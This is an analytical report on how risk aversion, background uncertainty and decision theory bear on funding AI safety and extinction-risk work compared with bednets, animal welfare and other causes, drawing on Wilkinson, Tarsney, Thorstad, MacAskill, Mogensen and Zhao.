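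Wilkinson accepts that some kinds of caution, such as that represented by an exponential utility function, persist through any finite number of repetitions. His stronger argument assumes an infinite universe with infinitely many similar choosers. To compare two outcomes, he adds up the differences in value within larger and larger regions of space and time. One outcome is better if its total eventually stays higher as the regions grow, whatever point they start from. With infinitely many independent repetitions, the option with higher expected value is certain to produce the better outcome, so no degree of caution can justify refusing it.

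Wilkinson thinks a 1% or even 0.1% probability that the universe is infinite is enough, except for people with extreme attitudes to risk. Weak correlations between choosers are also enough. Some people may tend to choose the opposite of what the funder chooses, but he argues they are probably a minority, because the people we know are more often like us than systematically opposed to us.

### Why shared facts do not average out

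Luck averages out only if it varies from one chooser to another. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment research is effective. If it is, a grant saves 1,000 lives in expectation, and otherwise it saves nobody. The grant's expected value is 300 lives, while the alternative saves 200 for certain.

If effectiveness varied independently between civilizations, a very large number of choosers would save close to 300 lives each on average, and the grant would clearly be better. But AI may be about equally hard to align everywhere. If so, there is a 30% chance that every chooser saves 1,000 lives and a 70% chance that none of them saves anyone. With r(p) = p², the grant is worth only 90 lives per chooser, and the cautious funder still prefers to save 200.

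The general result is simple when every chooser's outcome has the same variance, σ², and every pair of outcomes has the same correlation, ρ. The variance of the average over n choosers is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second term shrinks toward zero as n grows, but the first stays the same. If ρ is 0.1, the average over infinitely many choosers still has a tenth of the variance of a single choice.

Wilkinson anticipates that outcomes may depend on each other. He cites a version of the law of large numbers that allows for correlation if the outcomes have bounded variance and their correlation fades to zero as they get further apart. He thinks the second condition is plausible, because the result of a choice here should be less informative about results that are further away.

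That is reasonable for local luck, such as whether a particular research team has a good idea, but much less convincing for the difficulty of AI alignment or the nature of consciousness. If an alignment method fails here because of how learning systems work in general, it will probably fail in another galaxy too. Civilizations may build different kinds of AI, which would weaken the correlation, but there is no obvious reason for it to fade with distance.

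Wilkinson's argument can still show that a funder need not be cautious about local luck. If there are enough similar choosers, an evidentialist should fund the grant when it has higher expected value whether alignment is easy or hard. But if the grant is better only when alignment is easy, the funder's attitude to risk still matters. Correlated choices can then make a cautious funder more reluctant, because funding the grant is evidence that many civilizations are making the same bet and will win or lose together.

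### The evidentialist's wager

Causal decision theorists have no direct reason to accept Wilkinson's argument. For them, distant funders' choices are part of the background and matter only because they are uncertain.

Such a person may still be unsure that causal decision theory is correct. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that an altruist with even a little confidence in evidential decision theory should usually do what it recommends. When other people choose similarly, the stakes are higher under evidential decision theory because the altruist's choice is evidence about how much good all of them will do, while the stakes under causal decision theory stay the same.

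The main example is a choice between taking only box B and taking both box A and box B. Box A contains one dose of a lifesaving cure. Box B contains ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected the person to take only box B, and is otherwise empty. On the causal theory, taking both boxes saves one more life, because the contents are already fixed. On the evidential theory, taking only box B saves 8.8 more lives in expectation, because that choice is strong evidence that box B is full.

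With 99% confidence in the causal theory and 1% in the evidential theory, the weighted stakes are 0.99 lives for taking both boxes and 0.088 for taking one. The stakes on the evidential theory would have to be 11.25 times as high to reverse the decision. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that 1,025 other people facing similar problems would raise the stakes enough, even if taking one box made each of them only one percentage point more likely to do the same.

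A cautious funder could use the same reasoning to give Wilkinson's argument some weight. The two decision theories disagree only about which probabilities to use, so the funder can measure the stakes under both in lives saved. This makes the theories easier to compare than two moral views that disagree about what is valuable.

But the wager assumes that people should hedge when they are unsure which decision theory is correct, which MacAskill and colleagues call an open question. One difficulty is that a person can also be unsure how to hedge, then unsure how to deal with that uncertainty, and so on without end.

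A more immediate problem for a risk-averse funder is that the calculation with 1,025 people maximizes expected value across the two theories. If the funder applies Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² to the choice between theories too, a 1% chance that the evidential theory is correct gets a weight of 0.01%. The number of similar choosers needed then rises from 1,025 to about 114,000. A large enough universe could contain that many, but a funder who objects to basing decisions on small probabilities of enormous stakes can object to the wager for the same reason.

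A funder can accept the wager without being risk-neutral about AI alignment. The wager is an argument for acting on evidential decision theory, which still allows risk aversion about facts that are the same for every chooser.

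## What expected value recommends once risk aversion drops out

The background argument rebuts the objection that the option with the highest expected value is too risky, but it doesn't show that extinction-risk work is that option. Suppose a $1 million grant lowers extinction risk by 10^-9, and the funder counts only the 8.2 billion people alive today. The grant would save about 8 lives in expectation and the same money spent on bednets would save 200, so a risk-neutral funder would buy the bednets.

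Funders who count future people usually estimate a much higher value for the grant. But figures such as Bostrom's 10^16 lives assume that humanity, once rescued, survives for a billion years. If it died out from another cause a century later, the grant would have added only that century.

### How long a rescue lasts

Tarsney models this problem to test longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should mainly determine what we do. He compares two uses of $1 million. Public health programs would add 10,000 years of healthy life, or about 333 lives at 30 years each. Research on pandemic risks would raise the probability that an intelligent civilization still exists in a thousand years. He doesn't count any benefits of the research before then.

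Later events can cancel the research's success. If a war destroys civilization in the year 5000, it no longer matters whether the research saved civilization earlier. It also stops mattering if another intelligent species evolves on Earth or arrives from elsewhere, because a civilization would then exist either way. Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events. If they occur at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), and the expected value of the research is

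p × ∫ [E + S × n(t)] × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the chance of surviving the first thousand years, E is the value civilization produces on Earth each year, S is the yearly value from each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled t years after the first thousand. The integral adds up the value of all later years, giving less weight to years that are likely to come after a nullifying event.

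Tarsney chooses mostly pessimistic inputs. For p he uses his deliberately low estimate of 2×10^-14. He assumes that Earth keeps producing 6 billion years of healthy life each year, that settlers spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and that each star supports 300 million people. A second version of the model leaves out the stars. The table shows the value of the research divided by the value of the health programs.

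| Nullifying events per year | With space settlement | Earth only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00034 | 0.000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in 1 million | 47 million | 0.012 |

If civilization settles space, the research has the higher expected value as long as nullifying events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. If it stays on Earth, they must happen less often than about once every 83 million years. The rate matters so much in the space settlement case because a civilization that lasts ten times as long also reaches up to a thousand times as much space.

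The Earth-only result depends heavily on p. If a grant raised the chance of surviving the thousand years by 10^-7, it would beat the health programs at any rate below 6% a year, even if civilization then lasted only 17 more years on average. A grant that lowers this century's risk by 10^-7 raises that chance by less, because humanity also has to survive the next nine centuries. If each of those carries a 20% risk of extinction, p falls to about 1.3×10^-8, and the grant beats the health programs only at rates below 0.8% a year.

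Tarsney is reasonably confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100 per year, but he can't rule out a rate so low that no such event would be likely before the last stars burn out. He therefore asks how little confidence in a long future is enough to favor the research. Suppose humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of settling space and, if it does, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rate is 1 in a million or lower. The research is then worth at least 47 times as much as the health programs. If the funder adds a one-in-a-million chance that settlers build computers around stars to run 10^25 happy minds at each, the research is worth about 160 billion times as much. These minimum probabilities are judgments, and one reviewer of the paper suggested that the chance of such computers might be as low as 10^-1000.

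In a talk about the paper, Tarsney called longtermism "mostly robust" to the challenge, but warned that the result may depend on very small probabilities of astronomical payoffs. In the case where the research is worth 47 times as much, nearly all its value comes from a 2×10^-20 chance that it saves civilization and both optimistic conditions hold. Even with the wide background from earlier sections (an IQR of 10^20), a long shot needs a chance of about 5×10^-18 to dominate saving 333 lives. A cautious funder can therefore decline the research without violating dominance, despite the background uncertainty and the research's far higher expected value.

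### Why high risk can make prevention less valuable

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction this century is often a reason to expect less from spending on prevention, although people who think extinction is likely usually see it as a reason to spend more. If the danger persists, the people saved today, or their descendants, will probably die in the next catastrophe.

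His simplest model gives every century the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

With a 20% risk, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. With a 0.1% risk, it is worth 999.

Suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as dangerous as before. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r. Survival secures this century and a chance at later ones, worth v/r in total. Multiplying the two gives f × v, so the starting risk cancels out. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century's value whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. If the action instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk per century is higher, because the future it protects is expected to be shorter.

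These results rule out astronomical value in the simple model, but they don't show that bednets are better. At today's population, a century contains roughly 10 billion lifetimes, so a $1 million grant that removes a fraction f of this century's risk saves about 10^10 × f lives in expectation. That beats the 200 lives saved by bednets if f is more than one part in 50 million. On the earlier assumption that $100 billion would remove a tenth of the risk, the grant removes one part in a million and saves 10,000 lives in expectation, 50 times as many as bednets. But if the grant lowers a 20% risk by only 2×10^-14, it saves a thousandth of a life. The choice then depends mostly on how much the grant can reduce risk this century.

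Thorstad also considers cases where later centuries are more valuable, for example because humanity spreads through space. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, as a multiple of this century's value.

| Value of the Nth century from now | 20% risk per century | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grows with N | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Grows with N² | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
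| Grows with N³ | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth in the value of future centuries makes reducing extinction risk more valuable, but mainly for people who think the risk is low. If value stayed constant, even an action that cut the risk from 20% to 18% in every future century would be worth only about 0.56 times the value of one century.

### If the danger passes

The usual reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils". On this view, new technologies make the present unusually dangerous, but the risk will fall sharply once people learn to manage them. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the later risk is much lower, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

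f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V

where V is the value of the safe future. The second term is large only if humanity has a good chance of getting through the rest of the dangerous period and if the safe period is very safe. The next table again shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, with a 20% risk in each dangerous century.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
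|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3.0 |

Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect such a fall. One suggestion is that humanity will become wiser, but he finds little detail about how that would happen or why it would reduce risk so much. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, as rich countries do on clean air. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks that most worry pessimists come from technology. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, but they have so far neglected extinction risk.

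Space settlement would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but these contribute little to total existential risk. Toby Ord puts natural extinction risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks. Settlement might not protect against an engineered disease or a hostile AI system, because either could follow people to Mars.

Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single body that can manage the risks. This omission matters for a funder who works on AI, because AI may be the most plausible way for the risk to fall quickly.

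A funder also doesn't need to be confident that extinction risk will fall. Suppose there is a 99% chance that risk and value stay constant, and a 1% chance that two dangerous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.01% per century. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 1.7 centuries, compared with 0.1 if constant risk and value were certain. Thorstad's argument therefore weakens the case for prevention most for someone who is nearly certain that the danger will persist. A 1% chance is also far larger than the probabilities in Tarsney's optimistic cases, so relying on it is harder to dismiss as fanatical.

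### Improving the future as well as prolonging it

If AI could make a civilization stable enough to last for millions of years, it could also make a bad civilization last that long, so the quality of a civilization would matter as much as its survival.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argue that improving the future can rival reducing existential risk. They split the value of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Comparing an action x with doing nothing, b, gives

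(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first part is the value of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the value of improving the futures without one.

For example, suppose a strong world government would eliminate a 1% risk that terrorists kill everyone with a biological weapon, but would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and freedom, making the future 5% less valuable. Expected value would rise by about 1% from the better chance of survival and fall by about 5% from the lower quality of the future, so the government would be worse overall. Bostrom's rule of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe would still favor it.

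Improving the future that survivors would have may also offer larger gains than reducing the risk of extinction. If humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, eliminating the remaining risk would raise the future's expected value by only 11%. If surviving civilizations would typically achieve a tenth of what they could, raising that to a fifth would double the expected value. These illustrative figures compare the room for improvement without estimating how much improvement a million dollars would buy.

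Bostrom's rule would work well if nearly every possible future were either almost worthless or almost as good as possible. Some people expect this because any reasonably good civilization might eventually discover the best way to live. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid learning it. Others think the best uses of resources are thousands of times better than ordinary ones, so only a near-perfect civilization has much value. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but point out that different groups may divide space among themselves. If groups that use resources in the best way control 30% of the galaxies, the future has about 30% of its potential value, and a funder might be able to influence that share.

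MacAskill and Assadi think outcomes other than extinction could also become permanent this century. Laws and values usually change over time, but artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, could make them permanent. AGI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves and checking the copies against stored originals. Star systems may also be easy to defend, in which case the first division of space could last. MacAskill and Assadi consider a permanent outcome of this kind at least as likely this century as extinction. That is a judgment about technology nobody has yet used in this way, and it deserves as much caution as the estimates of extinction risk.

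If they are right, a funder interested in AI should consider much more than human survival. Promising areas include the values developers give advanced AI systems, the number of countries or companies that control those systems, the legal rights of digital minds and the timing of AGI. Forethought's page *William MacAskill* lists 2026 papers on the character of AI systems, an international project to build AGI and a global convention to govern rapid AI progress.

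The case for AI alignment work already depends partly on this reasoning. MacAskill and Assadi note that a funder who cared only about the survival of a civilization descended from ours would have little reason to support alignment work, because AI systems that killed everyone could continue such a civilization. Tarsney's model has the same limitation if the funder applies it to AI, since its target outcome is the existence of an intelligent civilization. To estimate the value of alignment work, the funder has to judge how much worse a future run by misaligned AI would be than one run by people.

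A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the paper, objects that most permanent outcomes with predictable effects would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. Such outcomes would already count as existential catastrophes, so Bostrom's rule would cover them. If the commenter is right, the disagreement is partly about terminology. Either way, a funder who has supported only work against extinction should also consider work against permanent dictatorship.

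Projects that try to shape which institutions and values last face the same doubts about success as projects to prevent extinction. It can also be harder to tell whether they help, because people disagree about which institutions and values should last, while nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be terrible. A project that protects the ability to change course relies less on the funder being right about those values. One example is promoting a rule that major treaties on space or digital minds expire unless governments renew them.

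### When expected value is undefined

All these calculations assume that the future has an expected value. Wilkinson thinks it may not, because of how civilizations could spread.

He imagines humanity settling many places so far apart that no disaster can reach them all. Each settlement may die out or found others. The more settlements there are, the less likely they are to all fail, so the total number of years that people live in them can become enormous. In Wilkinson's simplified version of this model, a total at least 100 times as large is only about 10 times less likely. Each step up in size therefore adds more to the expected value than the last, and the sum grows without limit. Because life in the settlements could be good or bad, the calculation has an infinite positive part and an infinite negative part, and their difference is undefined.

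A funder who gives this model any nonzero probability faces the same problem, and expected value then can't rank even saving a child above doing nothing. Wilkinson notes that a suitable form of risk sensitivity would avoid the problem by giving extreme outcomes less weight. That would be awkward for funders who have just concluded that they should be almost neutral to risk.

His alternative is to extend expected value theory:

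1. Arrange each option's possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. Compare the two options at each percentile: the median of one with the median of the other, and so on.
3. Leave out an equal slice at the top and bottom, and add up the differences that remain, weighted by probability.
4. Shrink the slices toward zero and see whether the total approaches a limit or keeps moving in one direction.

If the total stays positive, the first option is better. Saving a child becomes better than doing nothing, because it improves the outcome at every percentile by the same amount. Raising the chance of survival is better if the future is more likely to be extremely good than extremely bad, and worse if the reverse is true.

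One could question why the method makes the slices at the two ends equal. Wilkinson answers that only equal slices ensure that a gamble symmetric around some value is worth exactly that value. Another drawback is that the method violates Independence, the principle that mixing each of two options with the same third option should never change which of them is better.

In practice, this means that if the future leans toward good outcomes, any increase in the chance of survival, however small, outweighs any finite benefit to people alive today. If the future leans even slightly toward bad outcomes, the same increase is worse than any finite loss. A funder who went from thinking a good future slightly more likely than a bad one to thinking it slightly less likely would have to reverse the whole budget. The same reasoning applies to bednets, because saving children might slightly change the chance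 of extinction, and that change would count for more than the children's lives. Wilkinson cautions that a more complicated model of the future could make his method fail too.

### Bednets, wishes and unknown effects

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) argues that these indirect effects threaten even ordinary advice about giving. Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which arranges treats for seriously ill children. The malaria charity looks far better, because a wish costs about $7,500 on average, while GiveWell estimated in 2018 that preventing a young child's death with bednets cost about $4,500.

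But saving children also affects population size, the environment and the pace of invention. Some studies find that when more children survive, parents have correspondingly fewer, and others find a smaller reduction. A larger population could put more pressure on nature but also produce more ideas, so it is also unclear whether population growth would be good. These changes could slightly raise or lower the risk of extinction. If the future holds 10^16 lives, changing that risk by 2×10^-14 matters as much as 200 deaths, and nobody can predict such a small effect.

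Mogensen argues that evidence this weak doesn't justify exact probabilities. A reasonable person might instead have a set of probability estimates, all compatible with the evidence. He then applies the maximality rule, under which a person should prefer one option to another only if it has higher expected value on every estimate in the set. If even one reasonable estimate favors Make-A-Wish, the funder can't rank the two charities and may choose either.

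The maximality rule has a known weakness. Suppose someone has no precise probability for an event and is offered two bets in turn. The first pays $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does, and the second reverses these payoffs. Accepting both guarantees a $5 profit, yet the rule can permit the person to refuse each one. Mogensen considers an alternative that ranks options by their lowest expected value, but finds it too pessimistic for rationality to require it. He concludes only that nobody can yet rule out the maximality rule.

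AI and extinction-risk work at least aims to affect the long run, but Mogensen sees no good evidence that such projects succeed, and no prospect of getting any soon. If one reasonable estimate says that a grant lowers extinction risk by 10^-7 and another says that it raises it by 10^-9, the maximality rule doesn't require the funder to make the grant. Averaging the two estimates would favor the grant, but the funder would have to choose weights for them, and Mogensen thinks the evidence can't support that precision.

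This leaves a funder free to choose whether to support extinction-risk work. Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual recommendations of effective altruists are correct, but he can't find a convincing theory of choice that both supports them and takes the uncertainty seriously.

### Animals and other risky causes

A funder who does use definite probabilities should be nearly risk-neutral about every risky project, including those unrelated to extinction. Some of the strongest alternatives to reducing extinction risk are projects to help animals that may not be able to feel anything.

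Suppose $1 million would improve the lives of 100 million farmed shrimp. There is a 40% chance that shrimp are sentient, and if they are, each benefits by one ten-thousandth of a life equivalent. The project is worth 100 million × 0.0001 × 0.4 = 4,000 life equivalents, or 20 times as much as saving 200 people. If only people now alive counted, a grant to reduce extinction risk would need to lower it by about 5×10^-7 to match the project. These inputs are invented, and a thousandfold smaller benefit per shrimp would make the project worth only 4 life equivalents. But the example shows that a funder who rejects bednets as too cautious can't consistently ignore shrimp because they may not be sentient. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 scores, a shrimp project tied on expected value with the riskier of the near-term catastrophe projects.

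The background argument may even support the shrimp project more strongly, because its chance of success is 40% rather than one in millions. With an independent background and an IQR of only 10^9, the project would dominate saving 200 people at any chance of sentience above about 2%, which is also the break-even point for expected value.

The value of the shrimp project is probably not independent of background value, because whether farmed shrimp can suffer also affects the value of countless wild crustaceans' lives. If most of those wild animals live badly, the project works like insurance, doing the most good when the world is worse, which gives a cautious funder a further reason to choose it. If their lives are mostly good, the project does the most good when the world is already better, which gives a cautious funder a reason against it.

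Near-neutrality doesn't favor AI over other extinction risks either. Tarsney cites a 2017 estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that $250 billion spent on biosecurity would remove at least 1% of the extinction risk from biotechnology. They put that risk between 1.6×10^-6 and 2% over the next century. If returns are constant, $1 million would lower extinction risk by at least 6×10^-14 using the lowest risk figure and 8×10^-10 using the highest. Tarsney also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could reduce total extinction risk by one percentage point, which implies a reduction of 10^-7 per $1 million. Differences this large can easily outweigh any general argument for one cause over another.

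### Assumptions that put AI and extinction-risk work first

The thresholds in the table compare a $1 million grant with saving 200 people, except Tarsney's, which uses 333. A funder also has to check the other rows, because a grant that is better than bednets can still be worse than another risky project.

| Question | AI or extinction-risk work can come first if | Another choice is better or equally permissible if |
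|---|---|---|
| How much does the grant lower extinction risk? | By more than 2.4×10^-8, counting only people alive today; by more than 4×10^-9 in Thorstad's simple model with 20% risk per century | The reduction is smaller and a long, safe future is very unlikely: bednets |
| How long would the benefit last? | Risk soon falls to a low level; on Tarsney's low estimate of p, nullifying events come less than once in 7,400 years and humanity settles space | Risk stays high and the grant achieves little this century: bednets |
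| Would survival be good? | Good futures outweigh bad ones in expectation | Bad futures outweigh good ones: work to prevent suffering |
| Can a funder improve the future in other ways? | Such improvements fade, or cost more for the same gain | AGI makes institutions or values permanent and a funder can influence them cheaply: work on governance, AI values or digital minds |
| How bad would rule by misaligned AI be? | It would destroy most of the future's value (needed for AI alignment in particular, if the case rests on future value) | It would preserve most of that value: work on other extinction risks |
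| How much do animals of uncertain sentience count? | Little enough that helping them has lower expected value | A modest chance of sentience combines with large numbers and meaningful benefits: animal welfare |
| Does the future have an expected value? | Yes, or Wilkinson's method applies and the future leans toward good outcomes | It has none and no extension of the theory works: expected value gives no ranking |
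| How precise are the probabilities? | Every reasonable estimate favors the grant, or the funder can justify a single estimate | Reasonable estimates disagree and the maximality rule is correct: the funder may choose either way |

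## How much weight to give the argument in a budget

Large funders publish their reasons for accepting as much risk as they do. These reasons differ from the argument from background uncertainty, and comparing the two helps show what that argument could change in a real budget.

### What funders say about risk

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has distributed more than $4 billion. It says in *Hits-Based Giving* that it focuses on maximizing expected value and has no inherent preference for low or high risk. It would consider a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths exactly as promising as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

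Coefficient Giving adds some practical reasons to favor safer grants. It suspects that its estimates are more often too high than too low, and failed bets can do harm. Both reasons apply even to a risk-neutral funder, who should also correct an estimate of expected value that is probably too high.

Coefficient Giving was also an early funder of AI safety. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that very few people were thinking deeply about the risks of advanced AI in 2015 and that nobody could be sure the first grants would help. He now considers such early investments a risk well worth taking. More than 80% of the researchers from one training program Coefficient Giving supported went on to work in AI safety and security. This is evidence that the grants built up the field, but it doesn't show how much they lowered the risk of extinction.

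GiveWell puts more emphasis on evidence. After the US government cut foreign aid in early 2025, GiveWell (2025) approved about $18 million for urgent needs and explained why it had not yet granted more. It also spends money to reduce its uncertainty. Before renewing a flour fortification grant, it paid for a household survey in six Indian cities to find out how much fortified flour people were eating. A risk-neutral funder could make the same decisions, because better information often leads to better grants.

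Rethink Priorities builds risk aversion into its calculations. Its Cross-Cause Fund, launched in May 2026, combines 14 worldviews and estimates each recipient's impact under eight attitudes to risk. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first distribution was more than $700,000.

A worked example in Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how much the attitude to risk can matter. The table gives scores for a worldview that counts only humans, including those in the far future. The "upside-skeptical" attitude gives full weight to outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile, about 1% weight at the 99th, and none above the 99.9th.

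| Recipient | Risk-neutral score | Upside-skeptical score |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity fund | 1.12×10^31 | −5.18×10^29 |
| Nuclear fund | 1.11×10^31 | −5.21×10^29 |
| AI fund | 1.10×10^30 | −2.71×10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

Nearly all the value of the catastrophe funds comes from rare, enormous successes. If those successes are given little weight, the remaining outcomes are harmful on average. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* gives as one reason for not putting everything into AI that even a small amount of risk aversion favors a more diversified portfolio.

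None of these statements appeals to background uncertainty. The argument would change little for Coefficient Giving, which already aims to maximize expected value. It could matter more to Rethink Priorities, but its *Methodology* applies risk attitudes to each fund's own impact, which is closer to caution about the difference a fund makes than to caution about how the world turns out.

If Rethink Priorities instead applied the upside-skeptical attitude to the total value of the world, it could never rank a stochastically dominated option above the one that dominates it. The attitude amounts to a weighted average over percentiles with no negative weights, so a grant that dominated bednets would score at least as well as bednets.

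### One grant, one portfolio or the whole field

Funders usually defend risky grants by pointing to their whole portfolio. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, describes a $1 million research project that would save 5,000 lives if it worked. The same money could save almost 300 people through antimalarial treatments, so the research would save about as many lives in expectation if it had a 6% chance of success. Founders Pledge accepts the 94% chance of failure because it expects many such projects together to save as many lives as the treatments would. If it funded 20 independent projects like this one, there would be a 29% chance that all of them failed. With 100, the chance would be 0.2%.

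Rethink Priorities makes the same point about its Portfolio Builder, a tool for comparing sets of grants. A grant that looks too risky on its own may be acceptable as part of a set, depending on how the grants' outcomes are related.

This reasoning may apply even to a donor who makes only one grant and feels exempt from it. A commenter on *Against much financial risk tolerance*, a forum post about how philanthropists should invest, argues that small philanthropists have no reason to behave differently from large ones, because individuals make up the global portfolio. Rethink Priorities similarly tells donors that their gifts to its fund form part of a "megadonor".

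The reply is right for donors who care about the total value of the world, since that total includes every funder's results. For donors who care about the difference they make themselves, it matters which giving counts as their own. They still have to choose whether to consider each grant separately or all their lifetime giving together, and considering it together can make them much more willing to take risks.

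For example, *Most donors get risk wrong*, a post by a donation adviser, observes that donors often take enormous risks with their AI wealth but give very cautiously. Suppose the amount such a donor will eventually give depends on share prices, and the middle half of the possible amounts spans $500 million. At $5,000 per life, that is a range of 100,000 lives. A grant certain to save 200 people would then do little to reduce the uncertainty about the donor's lifetime impact.

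If this uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution and is independent of the project, a 1% chance of saving 40,000 people stochastically dominates saving 200, even when the donor counts only their own lifetime impact. Under the same assumptions, a one-in-10-million chance of preventing extinction does not dominate saving 200. Uncertainty about the donor's own finances can therefore justify funding a risky health policy campaign, but it is far too small to require funding the extinction project.

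### Zhao's argument from long series of choices

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao turns the appeal to portfolios into a general argument for expected value. Suppose 1,000 people have a deadly disease. One response has a 50% chance of saving all of them and otherwise saves nobody, while another saves 400 for certain. Many people would choose the safe response, although it saves 100 fewer lives in expectation.

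Suppose disease agencies around the world face 100 independent choices like this. Always taking the risky response has a 1.8% chance of saving fewer people in total than always taking the safe one. (Zhao gives 2.8%, which includes ties.) A cautious person who uses Buchak's formula with r(p) = p² values the risky response at 250 lives if the choice arises once, and so prefers the safe one, but prefers the risky response if the choice arises at least eight times.

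Zhao argues that for any long enough series of independent choices, even if the choices differ, almost everyone would prefer always taking the option with higher expected value to always taking the one with lower. The expected advantage grows in proportion to the number of choices, while the spread of results grows only with the square root of that number. Insurance companies rely on the same fact when they sell thousands of policies.

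The exceptions are extraordinarily risk-averse people, whose utility falls exponentially or faster as outcomes get worse. As an extreme example, Zhao describes a person who would rather lose $50 for certain than face a one in 10^30 chance of losing $100.

This establishes what people should want from a whole series of decisions, but a funder makes one decision at a time. Zhao connects the two through resolute choice, the principle that a person should adopt the best long-term plan and stick to it, even when a particular decision looks unattractive in isolation. A cautious funder who judges every grant separately may choose the safe option each time and end up with a set of grants they consider worse than the risky set.

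Zhao also gives a version of the argument that covers everyone's decisions. Each person should follow the rule that would be best if everybody followed it, and for a long series of independent choices, that rule is to maximize expected value. To the objection that no funder controls what the others do, Zhao answers that a funder who breaks the rule is claiming an exception that nobody else could claim on the same grounds. A funder who cares only about outcomes can reject this answer because it appeals to fairness.

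Zhao accepts two limits that matter for AI. The outcomes must be independent, since repetition doesn't help if a single coin toss decides every bet. The argument also fails if one decision has such high stakes that it outweighs all the others.

### Wilkinson's reply

Wilkinson responds in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that the exceptions are too common and too important to set aside. He considers a donor who can spend $50 either on surgery that cures one person of blindness or on lobbying that has a 1% chance of preventing 101 cases. The lobbying helps slightly more people in expectation, 1.01 rather than one. The table shows how many times the choice would have to arise before different cautious donors preferred to fund lobbying every time.

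| Donor's attitude to risk | Choices needed |
|---|---|
| Square-root utility | About 2,540 |
| Logarithmic utility, ln(v + 1) | About 5,060 |
| Buchak's formula, r(p) = p² | About 320,000 |
| Buchak's formula, r(p) = p⁴ | About 1.1 million |
| Exponential utility, if cautious enough to refuse once | Never |

The two figures for Buchak's formula are this report's own calculations. Wilkinson's paper gives 11 and 55, which can't be right. A donor who funds lobbying 11 times has a 90% chance of helping nobody, and under the formula with r(p) = p², those 11 attempts are worth only 1.1 people helped, compared with 11 for surgery. The correction strengthens his reply, because few donors will make the same choice 320,000 times. The corrected figures are this high partly because lobbying and surgery have such similar expected values. If lobbying could prevent 200 cases instead of 101, about 110 choices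 would be enough for the donor with r(p) = p² to prefer it.

Wilkinson agrees with much of the long-run argument. He proves that many cautious people come to rank options by expected value if they face the same choice often enough. He extends this result to a one-time choice followed by many other risky ones. The later choices act as background uncertainty, and he notes the connection to Tarsney's work.

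But cautious people can still depart from expected value in several situations. They can always take the safer of two options with equal expected value. Some people are so cautious that they will never face enough choices for the argument to work. The stakes of a single decision may also be too high for the argument to apply, as when a leader decides whether to start a war.

Another exception depends on rejecting resolute choice. A person who makes each decision based on what they expect to do later will still lean toward maximizing expected value early in life, but not at the end, when few choices remain. An elderly philanthropist writing a will, or a foundation about to spend its last money, could therefore choose safer options.

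Zhao and Wilkinson mostly agree about which cases the long-run argument covers, but they disagree about how much the remaining cases matter. Zhao is satisfied with a conclusion that covers almost all decisions, while Wilkinson thinks it is most important for a theory to get the highest-stakes decisions right. Wilkinson's point is decisive for a funder considering extinction risk, because Zhao's argument leaves out this kind of decision.

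### Why malaria grants average out and AI grants may not

Suppose a funder makes 1,000 malaria grants, each equally likely to save 100 or 300 people. If the results are independent, the total number of lives saved has an expected value of 200,000 and a standard deviation of about 3,200. The funder can be almost certain of saving close to 200,000 people without knowing which grants will do well.

GiveWell expects to grant close to $1 billion or more in 2026, across a growing number of programs. It reviews past grants and has found that some had more impact than it estimated and some had less, so some of the errors should cancel.

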